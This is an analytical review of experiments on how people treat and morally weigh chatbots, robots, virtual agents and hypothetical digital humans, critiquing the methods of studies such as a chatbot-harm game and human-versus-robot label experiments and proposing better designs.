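In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, Allen, Lewis and Caviola (2025) had 394 people recruited online talk to ChatGPT-4 and then play three rounds of a game with it. In each round, participants could "harm" the chatbot in return for a small payment or decline. The chatbot described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and thanked them if they declined. Most participants continued to deny that AI could truly feel or suffer, yet on average they chose harm in only 1.8 of the three rounds.

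A later version of the paper, *Moral Concern for AI*, reports results from 498 Americans who played with a newer model, GPT-4o. They chose harm in 1.4 rounds on average, or 47 per cent of the available chances, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier version. They did so less often in later rounds than in earlier ones. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the chatbot, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. An average of 1.4 could mean that nearly half of the participants harmed the chatbot every time and the rest never did, or that almost everyone did it once or twice.

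Lucius Caviola said in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview, that each act of harm earned participants five cents, so someone who always declined gave up 15 cents. People did more harm when the researchers repeated the study with more money at stake. Participants rated the chatbot's capacity to suffer before and after the game. Most chose zero or close to it both times, though ratings rose very slightly after the game.

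The researchers also tested whether people simply disliked reading about pain. They told a separate group that the replies had been written before the study began and that clicking only determined which one appeared. Everything else was the same, including the pleas. According to Caviola, people in this group were "completely willing to harm", though he gave no figure. They were also much less likely to feel they had interacted with "someone". So the disturbing text alone does not explain the reluctance, and participants apparently had to think something was responding to them.

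### How strong the reluctance is

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bartneck's participants could feel sorry for the robot and still obey, and his experiments recorded mainly whether they obeyed. Horstmann's participants and the chatbot players had no experimenter pressing them to continue, and their reluctance affected what they did. People who know the victim is a machine evidently still feel some reluctance to hurt it, but that reluctance is weak. An experimenter's urging overcame it in all of Bartneck's participants, and five cents overcame it about half the time. In Milgram's Proximity version, by contrast, 60 per cent of teachers refused to finish despite similar urging.

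The reluctance is hard to reconcile with the view that moral concern depends entirely on believing the victim is human, or entirely on believing it is sentient. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, writes that people intuitively treat sentience as a key basis for moral concern. If it were the only basis, people who rated the chatbot's capacity to suffer at zero would presumably have taken the money. In the interview, Caviola accepts that perceived consciousness matters but argues that other things matter too. However, declining to harm the chatbot shows moral concern for it only if people declined for its sake, and there are several other possible reasons.

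### Reluctance without belief

Participants may not have denied the chatbot's suffering as firmly as their ratings imply. The researchers had told them that experts could not rule out real suffering. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the chatbot suffers, and would pay more than five dollars to spare it if she were sure. Then avoiding that 1 per cent risk is worth more than five cents to her, and she should decline. She might still honestly choose zero or one on a scale from zero to 100. Milgram's participant who would not "take that chance" with someone he knew reasoned similarly. The researchers themselves took a similar precaution by instructing the chatbot not to experience true suffering.

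Surveys disagree about how common such doubts are. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But in a survey described in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two thirds of people credited tools like ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness. Caviola suggests that people who are even slightly unsure will choose a point just above the bottom of the scale. If so, many people have the small doubt on which this explanation depends.

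The results from the group that saw prewritten replies don't rule out that participants were reluctant because they thought the chatbot might suffer. Caviola takes that group's willingness to harm as evidence that reluctance depends on feeling that someone is there rather than on believing the chatbot is conscious. But if the replies already exist, no chatbot is present to suffer when the participant clicks, so the instruction removed both that feeling and the chance of suffering. A better test would keep the chatbot live and convince participants that it could not feel anything. Researchers could also check whether people who rated its capacity to suffer at zero were as reluctant to harm it as those who rated it slightly higher.

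Participants typically explained that they did not think the chatbot could suffer, but that hurting it was still wrong and they did not want to be that type of person. Someone who thinks this way is protecting her own character, not showing moral concern for the chatbot, though she may have learned to dislike cruelty by caring about beings that do suffer. The higher rates of harm among people with psychopathic traits fit this explanation, but they would also fit real concern for the chatbot. The results with prewritten replies are a problem for the simplest form of this explanation. Those participants also clicked on "Harm" for money and read the same pleas, so anyone who merely disliked looking cruel should have hesitated there too. The dislike must therefore depend on having a target that responds.

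Under the media equation, people would spare a machine out of politeness. The chatbot players had just talked with their victim, and it thanked them when they spared it. However, Horstmann and colleagues found that the robot's friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on, which is surprising if people were returning a courtesy. People also seem to treat machines less decently when they have something to gain. In nine experiments by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, in *Algorithm exploitation*, people playing economic games expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated less with it. Unlike the chatbot in Allen's study, those partners did not plead or describe any pain, and the pleading may explain the difference.

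Only two of the 14 people who left Nao on did so out of curiosity, to see whether they could go on interacting with it. In the chatbot game, curiosity should have encouraged harm, since the most interesting button was the one marked "Harm". Satisfied curiosity may help explain why harm became less common in later rounds, after people had seen what happened, though guilt after reading the first plea could equally explain it.

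Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, which is a serious problem for the study with Nao. On average, participants rated the sentence about switching it off midway between a request and a free choice, so they were unsure what the experimenter expected. A robot that suddenly begs for mercy could seem to be part of a test, and the considerate answer is obvious. The experimenter had said that nobody could see or hear them, but they knew that cameras were recording. The online chatbot players had no experimenter in the room. They may still have wanted to look decent, but people who received prewritten replies should have held back for the same reason, and apparently they did not.

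The most plausible explanations for people's behaviour towards the chatbot are that they thought there was a small chance it could suffer, and that they disliked treating a responsive thing cruelly. Nobody has yet separated the two. If the first is right, behaviour still depends on belief about sentience, but that belief can be much weaker than what a questionnaire would normally count as belief. Pity seems to have played a larger part with Nao, judging by the reasons people gave, though researchers asked for these only after people had made their decision.

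### Appearance as well as belief

Bartneck's robot differed from Milgram's learner both in what people believed about it and in how it looked and sounded. It had mechanical arms and a synthesised voice, and it talked about its circuits. The gap between 450 and 315 volts could come from the belief that the robot was not human, from the belief that it felt nothing, or from a response to its appearance that did not depend on either belief. Bartneck and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with more humanlike robots.

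People can feel reluctance or distress about harming a machine that doesn't look human, as they did with the chatbot, which had only words. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who watched a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, showed increased bodily arousal and reported empathic concern for it. But appearance may affect how much people care. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people to judge how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. Each description combined different features so that the researchers could estimate the effect of each one. All 11 features made harm seem more wrong, and a humanlike physical body had one of the largest effects, along with social qualities such as expressing emotion and cooperating.

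Greater concern for an AI described as having a humanlike body does not show that appearance matters independently of belief, because readers may infer from the description that the AI has a humanlike capacity for pain. The same problem affects any comparison between a robot and a human, since people use appearance to judge what something can feel. To isolate the effect of believing that a figure is human, researchers have to show everyone the same figure and tell some people that it is human and others that it is a machine.

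## The same face labelled human or robot

The cleanest way to test the effect of belief is to show everyone the same photograph and change only the label, "human" or "robot". The experimenter assigns the labels at random, so the groups should not differ much in temperament, and any consistent difference between their reactions must come from what they believe.

Many experiments that compare humans with machines also vary how the two look. Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments*, showed people a human-looking figure and a robot-looking figure in embarrassing situations. Participants felt embarrassed for both, but reported more cognitive empathy (understanding of another's state of mind) for the human-looking one. The figure's appearance or participants' beliefs about what it was could explain the difference.

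Changing only the label still changes more than one belief, because someone who reads "robot" will probably also conclude that the figure feels nothing.

### One photograph, two labels

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, used this method to study reactions to "perfectly humanlike" robots, which do not yet exist. In Study 1, 204 people watched a short video of a very lifelike robot head, to make the idea of such robots believable. Each then saw a photograph of either an existing robot or a person. The researchers told some of those who saw a person that the photograph showed an advanced humanoid robot. Participants rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with the robot or person in the photograph.

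In Study 2, 301 people imagined shopping at a pharmacy. One group saw a photograph of a woman who supposedly worked there, another saw the same photograph with the label "robot", and a third saw Erica, a real robot clearly recognizable as one. The table gives the average ratings from all the studies that used a human photograph with both labels. All scales run from 0 to 10, and higher comfort scores mean less unease.

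| | Photograph labelled human | Same photograph labelled robot | Recognisable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: comfort | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 |
| Study 2: comfort | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |
| Study 2: consciousness and soul | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Study 3: rating of the service | 6.83 | 5.27 | – |
| Study 3: living, biological being | 7.62 | 0.95 | – |
| Study 3: consciousness, soul, empathy and experience of meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 | – |
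| Study 5: rating of the service | 6.44 | 5.67 | – |

In Study 1, appearance and label mattered about equally. Comfort rose by 1.37 points from existing robots to human photographs labelled as robots, and by another 1.34 when the label changed to "human". In Study 2, the label mattered more than twice as much as the face. The face hardly affected judgements about the mind. A perfectly human appearance raised the rating of consciousness and soul by less than one point, while the label "human" raised it by almost seven.

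The label's effect on comfort and service ratings varied widely, with a Cohen's d of 0.54 in Study 1, 1.52 in Study 2, 0.69 in Study 3 and 0.30 in Study 5. The Study 5 estimate is probably the most reliable, because that study was the largest of the four and the only one the researchers preregistered by publicly recording their plans before collecting data.

### From biology to mind

A mediation analysis of Study 2 tested whether people are less comfortable with the robot because they think it lacks a mind. About two thirds of the label's effect on comfort passed through the ratings of consciousness and soul. But among people who saw either robot picture, those ratings barely predicted comfort, with a correlation of 0.18. Most of the apparent mediation therefore comes from the difference between the human group and the robot groups, and any other quality that people attribute to humans but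 not to robots could have produced a similar result.

In Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues tested a longer causal chain. They proposed that the label makes people think of the figure as non-biological, so they deny it a mind and therefore rate its service lower. The 201 participants saw a picture of a woman who worked in a health shop. The robot group read that such robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", and that they would look and move exactly like humans, pass as human in long conversations and do everything human employees could do.

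The results fit the chain. Once the analysis held the ratings of biology and mind constant, the label had no significant effect on service ratings. The chain accounted for an estimated 1.07 points of the total gap of 1.56. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.03 to 2.33, so the true effect could be close to zero.

A more basic problem is that asking whether a figure is a "biological being" comes close to asking whether it is a human or a robot, so the rating will seem to explain the label's effect even if something else causes it. To test the role of biology directly, researchers would have to vary it, for example by describing one robot as made of silicon and another as grown from living cells. De Freitas and colleagues suggest future research on robots made partly of biological material.

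### Persuading people that robots could have minds

Study 4 directly changed participants' beliefs about robot minds. Each of 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds as humans do or that they could not. Participants then wrote why the professor's arguments were probably true, a technique that tends to make people adopt a view. Those who watched the case for robot minds rated the possibility at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 3.02 in the other group.

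Everyone then saw a picture of Erica. The group that had heard the case for robot minds expected to be more comfortable with such a robot in a shop (5.11 compared with 3.88) and in a restaurant (5.19 compared with 3.71). They were also more interested in having it as a companion, though still not very interested (3.50 compared with 1.87). The effects were medium-sized (d between about 0.45 and 0.6).

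Every group in Study 4 watched a video, so we cannot tell from that study alone whether one lecture raised comfort or the other lowered it. In the pharmacy study, people who had heard no lecture gave Erica a comfort rating of 3.92, almost the same as the Study 4 group that had heard the case against robot minds. This suggests that the lecture arguing for robot minds caused most of the difference, although the two studies involved different people and different shops.

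Study 4 is the closest De Freitas and colleagues came to separating belief in a mind from belief that the figure is human, since all participants knew that Erica was a robot. But they measured whether participants thought robots could eventually be conscious, which participants could believe without thinking that Erica was conscious. An enthusiastic lecture about what robots might become could simply make people like robots more. Participants had also just written an argument for one side and may have wanted to answer consistently.

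### Learning that the employee is a robot

In Study 5, the researchers told one of three groups that a pictured employee was human, asked for ratings, then revealed that she was a robot and asked again. The second ratings averaged 5.53, about the same as the 5.67 from people who had known from the start that she was a robot, and well below the 6.44 from people who rated her as a human. The final sample was 610 people.

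So a good first impression did not protect the robot once people knew what it was. But participants had only seen a picture and read a description, which gave them little to become attached to. Someone who had worked beside the robot for a year might react differently to learning what it was. De Freitas and colleagues also point out that participants may have resented being surprised.

Two days earlier, participants had answered questions about their general attitude to robots, including whether robots "will always count for less than humans" morally. The 65 per cent who valued robots least rated the robot's service 1.27 points lower than the human's. Among the other 35 per cent, the ratings did not differ significantly. This pattern appeared only when participants knew from the start that the employee was a robot. Those who were surprised to learn it gave low ratings whatever their attitude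 to robots.

### Essentialism or ordinary doubt

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. De Freitas and colleagues extend the term to robots that match humans in everything except species. They explain the bias by psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that members of a natural kind share a hidden, inborn nature that makes them what they are. People see a perfect copy of a painting as lacking something the original has. On this account, they see a perfect copy of a person the same way, and they take biology as the sign that the hidden nature is present.

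The researchers had first interviewed people about robots that would be indistinguishable from humans in every way. Most still preferred humans, and when pressed for a reason, many cited biology, saying that living things have qualities such as consciousness or a soul that robots fundamentally lack. De Freitas and colleagues add that people are motivated to favour their own species, and that they deny robots a mind when it suits them. A later experiment on robots in dangerous work was meant to show this.

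A simpler explanation is that people doubt that a robot could be conscious. Presumably no machine they have used has seemed to feel anything, and a photograph of a woman gives them no reason to think this one is different. De Freitas and colleagues argue that their descriptions made the robot equal to a human, so that denying it a mind was irrational. Study 3 did describe the robots as indistinguishable from humans in every way, which might seem to include the mind, but the details that followed were about looks, movement, conversation and work. A participant could take the description to mean that nobody could tell the difference, and still doubt without contradiction that the robot had experiences. The researchers chose to ask about consciousness and souls partly because these are hard to verify.

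The two explanations are compatible, since essentialism could be why people doubt that robots are conscious. But they predict different responses to evidence of consciousness. If people are making an honest judgement about machines, the evidence should narrow the gap between robot and human. If they are defending a boundary around their own species, we would expect them to resist the evidence, or to accept it and still prefer the human.

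Most of the results fit both explanations. A person who learns that an employee is a robot will rate it lower whether she is loyal to humans or has inferred that it has no mind. The lecture study (Study 4) somewhat favours honest doubt about robot minds, because a single video shifted opinion considerably. The group that had heard the case for robot minds also thought that robots like Erica blurred the line between humans and machines more (5.06 compared with 4.08), yet felt more comfortable with them. If discomfort came mainly from wanting to keep humans and machines distinct, their comfort should have fallen. But the study did not include a human employee, so it cannot show whether people who were convinced that robots were conscious would still prefer humans.

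The questionnaire on attitudes to robots does not separate the explanations either, although it seems to favour speciesism. Someone who is sure that robots feel nothing will agree that humans may use them however they like, and so will score high on the scale without any loyalty to her species. To use the scale as evidence, researchers would need to compare people who differ in their attitudes but agree about what robots can feel.

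De Freitas and colleagues also cite 2019 research by Lucius Caviola and others, which found that people gave more moral concern to humans with severe mental disabilities than to more intelligent monkeys. This is better evidence that species matters in its own right, because it concerns moral judgement and does not depend on doubts about machines. But participants may have thought that the humans could suffer more, even though the monkeys were more intelligent.

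Sytsma and Snater asked people about exact duplicates of their own bodies and found that biology is also not always enough to convince people that something has a mind. If that result is reliable, people may doubt that a being has a mind because it is an artificial copy, as well as because of what it is made of.

### Comfort and moral concern

All five studies measured how people would feel about being served by the robot in the picture, not whether they thought it would be wrong to hurt it. These feelings can differ from moral concern. A customer may feel uneasy with a nervous trainee pharmacist and still be horrified to see him injured, or be comfortable with a vending machine and not care if someone kicks it.

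Opinions about service depend heavily on whether the employee seems able to do the job. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,191 effect sizes from customer service research, examines how perceived humanlikeness, warmth and competence lead to customers' intentions. None of these is a judgement about the employee's own welfare. The attitude questionnaire in Study 5 included moral questions, such as whether robots indistinguishable from humans should have legal protection from torture. But participants answered it two days before they saw any employee, so it cannot show whether the label changed their moral concern. In Study 4, participants chose which of two organisations would receive a one-dollar donation. One was the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, which 50 per cent chose after the case for robot minds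 and 40 per cent after the case against. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had described the society as promoting the development of humanlike robots, so choosing it did not necessarily express concern for them.

The five studies therefore provide strong evidence that, when appearance stays the same, the word "robot" greatly reduces how much mind people attribute to a figure. They do not show how much that reduces moral concern.

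### Figures run by a person or a program

Virtual reality researchers have used the same kind of label for longer. Participants meet a figure on a screen or in a headset and are told either that another person controls it or that a program does. The figure usually behaves the same way in both cases.

According to the media equation, social cues are enough to make people respond socially, so the label should make little difference. Jim Blascovich and colleagues propose instead that deliberate responses, such as deciding whether to help, are stronger when people believe they are dealing with a human, while automatic reactions should be the same either way. Their distinction resembles Gendler's contrast between belief and alief.

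Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015) combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis, *Avatars Versus Agents*, and found that figures had more social influence when people thought a human was in control. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) object in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* that the analysis pooled people's impressions, emotions, task performance and bodily reactions. We can learn little about moral concern from an average of such different measures.

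Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss analysed each outcome separately in a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 studies in immersive virtual reality, with 911 participants. Believing that a human controlled the figure increased social presence, the sense of being with someone real, by 0.65 and improved opinions of the figure by 0.30, measured in Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples). It had no detectable effect on behaviour. The difference in social presence was larger in neutral tasks than in unpleasant ones, so the label may matter less in situations where someone gets hurt.

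The effect on social presence is less consistent than the average implies. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* reports that only about half of the studies it covered found more presence when people thought a human was in control. It also describes an experiment by Lim and Reeves in which players of a computer game showed more bodily arousal when they believed a person was controlling their opponent. That result is some evidence against the idea that the label doesn't affect automatic reactions.

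The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which covers robots and chatbots as well as virtual figures, comes closest to measuring concern. It includes 146 studies that compared a machine partner with a human partner who performed equally well. People were less prosocial towards machines, for example sharing less money with them (g = 0.65, nine studies), and showed less "moral engagement", a category that includes moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt (g = 0.38, eight studies). Both results varied little between studies.

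The finding on behaviour seems to contradict Felnhofer and colleagues, who found no effect. The results probably differ because the studies measured different kinds of behaviour. Felnhofer and colleagues interpret the behaviour they measured as automatic, whereas dividing money takes a decision. If that explains the difference, both results fit Blascovich's theory.

Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machine partners less than human ones when the two looked different (g = 0.54), but not significantly less when they looked alike (g = 0.06). They could not say whether matching appearances would also close the gap in moral engagement, because those results varied too little between studies to justify looking for causes of the variation.

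On this evidence, a label alone has little effect on liking, but De Freitas and colleagues found that the robot label clearly reduced comfort. But their participants only imagined meeting the robot. In Zhou's meta-analysis, people who imagined an encounter rated machines well below humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to customers' needs (g = 0.71), while studies with real interactions found no significant difference. The preference for human shop assistants might therefore shrink once people had dealt with a convincing robot.

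### Exploiting a partner

de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013), in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, kept the face and behaviour identical. Their participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by exploiting the other but both do worse if both try it. Points improved a player's chance of winning $100. The partner was a virtual face that showed either cooperative emotions, such as regret after exploiting the participant, or competitive ones, such as joy. Some participants believed that another person was controlling the face, and others knew it was a program. In fact a program always made the choices, by copying the participant's previous move.

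When participants thought the partner was human, they cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds with the cooperative face and 55 per cent with the competitive one. When it was presented as a program, they cooperated in 64 and 54 per cent. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and de Melo and colleagues conclude that the belief had a powerful effect. That conclusion is too strong for the data, because only 84 people remained in the analysis, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a gap this large between the two differences (18 and 10 percentage points) would arise by chance about half the time.

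A game like this is also a flawed measure of concern, because exploiting a human partner reduces that person's chance of winning $100, while a program has no use for the money. Participants may treat the program worse only because they understand that it has nothing to lose, which could partly explain the gap in prosocial behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* examines the instructions in more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines, and reports that the experiments differ drastically in what the machine earns and what participants learn about it.

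Guilt is closer to moral concern than generosity is. A later paper, *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016), reaches the conclusion in its title. But guilt over exploiting a partner raises the same problem, because a person who takes money from a program has little to feel guilty about unless she thinks the program minds losing it.

*People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment on mistreatment that doesn't involve money. In an online ball-tossing game, 244 people saw another human either include a virtual AI player or leave it out. Participants threw the AI the ball more often when it was left out. The researchers say people do the same for an excluded human, but they base this on earlier studies. The experiment had no group that believed the same player was human, so we can't tell from it how much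 the label matters. Participants may also have thrown the ball out of a habit of fairness, without feeling anything for the player.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments asked people to injure a figure, or to judge someone who did, while varying only whether they thought it was human. Zhou and colleagues sorted the outcomes they pooled into 23 types, none of which is harm or aggression. A direct test would keep the face and the harm the same, vary only whether the face is labelled human or robot, and measure what participants think the victim can feel.

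Slater's virtual learner would be a good starting point. Half the participants would learn that a woman in another room controlled the figure with her own face and voice, and that she would receive every shock they gave. The other half would learn that a program controlled it. The shocks could be mild, since the experiment would compare the two groups rather than test how far people will go.

Before the first shock, participants would estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the victim would feel pain. A percentage would capture the small doubts that may have stopped people from hurting the chatbot for five cents. The question would come first because people who have already hurt someone have a reason to decide that the victim felt no pain. The experimenter would then record who refused to continue, and ask how wrong it would be to continue.

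The most important comparison would be between people who gave the same estimate under different labels. If they still treated the woman better than the program, the belief that she is human would matter independently of the estimate. If the label's effect is as large as the gap in moral engagement that Zhou and colleagues report, the experiment would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would require about four times as many.

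As with any mediation analysis, measuring the estimates would not establish what caused the difference, so the experimenter would also have to change them. In each group, the experimenter could tell some participants that the victim would feel the shocks and others that she would not, because a doctor had numbed the woman's arm or because the program could not feel pain. It would be difficult to convince participants that a program can suffer, since people in the pharmacy study attributed very little mind even to a robot with a perfectly human face.

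## Judging harm to digital humans said to suffer as we do

Carter Allen, the first author of the study that paid people to hurt a chatbot, also tried the simplest way to make people believe that a program suffers, which is to tell them it does. In Allen's 2024 study, posted that July on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and also listed there under Caviola's name, participants read that digital humans would suffer exactly as we do. On average they did not accept this, and they judged harm to digital humans less than half as bad as harm to a biological human.

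### Chimpanzees and digital humans

Allen recruited 400 Americans, matched to the population in age, gender and politics, and analysed the answers of 397. Participants imagined a future in which computers simulate whole people in exact detail, including their bodies and brains. They read that these digital humans would have the same mechanisms as biological humans and therefore exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure. They also read about chimpanzees, likewise described as able to suffer as much as a typical human.

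Participants used sliders to rate each kind of being's intelligence, its capacity to suffer and how bad it would be to harm it, from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human. They then discussed one of the two beings with a chatbot and could change their ratings. The table gives the average ratings of each being from the half of the participants who discussed it.

| | Chimpanzees, before | Chimpanzees, after | Digital humans, before | Digital humans, after |
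|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Participants thought digital humans were considerably more intelligent than chimpanzees, so a low opinion of their abilities cannot explain the low harm rating. The rating might instead reflect doubt about whether digital humans suffer.

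The suffering ratings averaged 53.7, but probably few participants gave a rating close to that. The standard deviation was 36.5. It would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the slider, so they must have clustered towards the two ends. Many people apparently accepted most of what they had read about digital suffering, and many others accepted almost none of it.

### How much the doubt about suffering explains

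Allen used a regression to estimate how harm ratings varied with suffering ratings when intelligence ratings, the kind of being and the time of the rating stayed the same. Each extra point of suffering went with 0.65 extra points of harm. We can use this slope to estimate how people would have rated harm to digital humans if they had fully accepted the description:

44.4 + 0.65 × (100 − 53.7) = 74.5

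On this estimate, doubt about suffering accounts for about 30 of the 56 points that separate digital humans from biological ones. People would be discounting digital humans by the other 25 or so points for some other reason, perhaps because they are digital. Allen calls discrimination on that basis "substratism", by analogy with speciesism.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives a similar result. Participants rated harm to chimpanzees 39.5 points higher than harm to digital humans, and the difference in suffering ratings predicts only 21.8 of those points. Digital humans were rated more intelligent, and higher intelligence slightly raised harm ratings, so about 20 points remain unexplained. But people may also value chimpanzees because they are rare, or simply because they exist and digital humans do not.

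These calculations illustrate what the slope implies, but they are weak evidence of what people would do if they changed their minds. Allen did not assign anyone a belief about suffering before these first ratings, so the slope partly reflects differences between people. A generally compassionate person may move both sliders to the right without one rating causing the other, which would make the slope too steep. Careless or imprecise suffering ratings would make it too shallow, because random error in a predictor weakens its apparent effect. The slope also combines ratings of chimpanzees and digital humans, which may not follow the same line.

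A modest change in the slope would greatly change the conclusion. If each point of suffering really added a full point of harm, the predicted rating would be 90.7, and the unexplained discount would shrink from about 25 points to 9. The slope's standard error of 0.02 greatly understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only chance variation in who took part.

### Four exchanges with a chatbot

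Participants wrote down why they had given their harm rating, then exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming the being would be as bad as harming a typical human. Harm ratings for digital humans rose by 12.5 points and suffering ratings by 10. The ratings for chimpanzees, which had started near the top of the scale, rose by 3.7 and 2.7 points.

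People tend to change an answer just because someone asks again, so Allen compared each change with the change among participants who had discussed the other being. The effect on harm ratings for digital humans was medium-sized (d = 0.59).

If the conversation worked by convincing people that digital humans suffer, higher suffering ratings should explain most of the rise in harm ratings. The post reports an indirect effect through suffering ratings of only 0.60 points for digital humans (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 1.25), about a twentieth of the 12.5-point rise. Taken at face value, this means the chatbot changed people's moral judgements almost entirely in some other way.

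But the figure may be a mistake. The post gives an indirect effect of 5.92 for chimpanzees, more than the entire rise in their harm rating. For a 2.7-point rise in suffering to produce that effect, each point would have to add more than two points of harm. For digital humans, a 10-point rise multiplied by the slope of 0.65 gives 6.5, which is close to 5.92. Most likely, the two figures were swapped. If so, beliefs about digital humans' suffering accounted for roughly half of the increased concern for them. Allen published the data, so anyone could check this by repeating the analysis.

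GPT-4o also sorted the participants' messages by topic after the study and classified most as being about whether the beings could suffer. This fits the idea that people mainly disputed the suffering, although people may argue about a factual question because it is easier than defending indifference.

Participants may also have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers hoped for, which psychologists call a demand effect. A chatbot had argued for a higher rating over four rounds, and then a page showed participants their earlier rating and invited them to change it if their view had changed. Comparing them with the group that discussed chimpanzees does not solve this problem, because that group was under no pressure to raise its ratings of digital humans. Participants who found the chatbot more respectful changed their harm ratings more, which could mean that courtesy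 made its arguments more persuasive or that participants agreed to return the courtesy.

Allen acknowledges that demand effects probably explain some or much of the change, and planned to question the same people again about a month later. If their ratings were still higher then, politeness to the chatbot would be a less plausible explanation.

### When people reject what they are told to assume

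Allen described digital humans as suffering as we do, and participants were meant to assume this for the sake of argument. Because they did not, their harm ratings are hard to interpret.

Suppose two people both rate harm to a digital human at 40. The first thinks it can suffer only 40 per cent as much as a biological human, and she counts all of that suffering. The second accepts that it suffers just as much but thinks digital suffering matters only 40 per cent as much. Only the second is a substratist, because the first gives equal suffering equal weight, even though she may be wrong about how much digital humans suffer. An average rating of 44.4 could come from people of either kind or from any mixture of the two.

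The suffering ratings are ambiguous too. A rating of 54 could mean that a digital human feels pain about half as strongly as we do, or that there is about an even chance that it feels pain just as we do. The second reading makes more sense for an exact copy of a person, since it is hard to see why such a copy would feel everything half as strongly. Someone who thought this way might rate harm at about 50 only because she was unsure whether the copy felt pain.

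Participants had some reason to resist the stipulation that digital humans suffer as we do. The description presented this suffering as a result of copying the brain and body. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells or a soul can accept everything about the copy and still reject that conclusion. Participants then used a slider to rate how much they themselves thought digital humans would suffer, which invited disagreement. They did not fully accept the stipulation about chimpanzees either, rating their suffering at 87.3 instead of 100.

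Experimenters can't easily give people better evidence for the stipulation that digital humans suffer as we do. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we can't yet settle whether AI systems can be conscious, partly because no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted. An experimenter can convince people that an actor's shocks are real by letting them feel one, but no similar demonstration could convince them that a simulated person feels pain.

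The next step is to look only at participants who rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 100. If they also rated harm at or near 100, they would show little sign of substratism. Doubt that digital humans can suffer could not explain a harm rating of 70 in this group. People who fully accepted the stipulation about chimpanzees would be a useful comparison, because they might also rate harm below 100 for reasons unrelated to what a mind runs on.

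Even so, the people who accept the stipulation are self-selected and may already be sympathetic to digital minds, in which case their ratings would not show how sceptics would judge harm if they were convinced. The comparison could also miss participants who don't care about digital humans, the people it is meant to find. They may feel awkward about giving digital humans 100 for suffering and 20 for harm, and lower the suffering rating so that the two answers agree.

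Researchers could also compare digital humans with an animal whose suffering people doubt to the same degree. If participants rated the animal's capacity to suffer at about 54 and harm to it at 44, they would be treating digital humans like any other being whose capacity for pain is in doubt. If they rated harm to the animal much higher, that would mean they gave weight to its being an animal, apart from its capacity to suffer.

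### Assuming that the experience is real

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers, asking them to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). More respondents agreed than disagreed that such a system deserved respect, legal protection and the sort of care that people give to pets. But they supported protecting its welfare much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Both groups were divided on whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake.

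This may not be evidence of substratism, even though respondents withheld concern from an AI they were asked to assume had subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience to include seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so a respondent could imagine a system that saw colours but never suffered, and reasonably decide that its welfare needed little protection. Respondents may also have privately doubted that the AI had subjective experience, as Allen's participants did openly.

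Fear could also have played a part. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Someone can think that a being matters for its own sake and still oppose protecting it because it threatens others.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67 per cent among the public and 65 per cent among AI researchers. These thresholds are high compared with the slight doubt that may have led people to give up five cents to spare a chatbot, perhaps because "moral consideration" sounds like a more serious commitment than giving up five cents.

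### A colleague called Emma

If people reject a stipulation, researchers can add details and test which ones make digital feelings more believable. Ladak and Caviola did this in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, with one main experiment and four supplementary ones that had 3,455 participants in total. Caviola described the main experiment, which had more than 1,000 participants, in the interview with PRISM.

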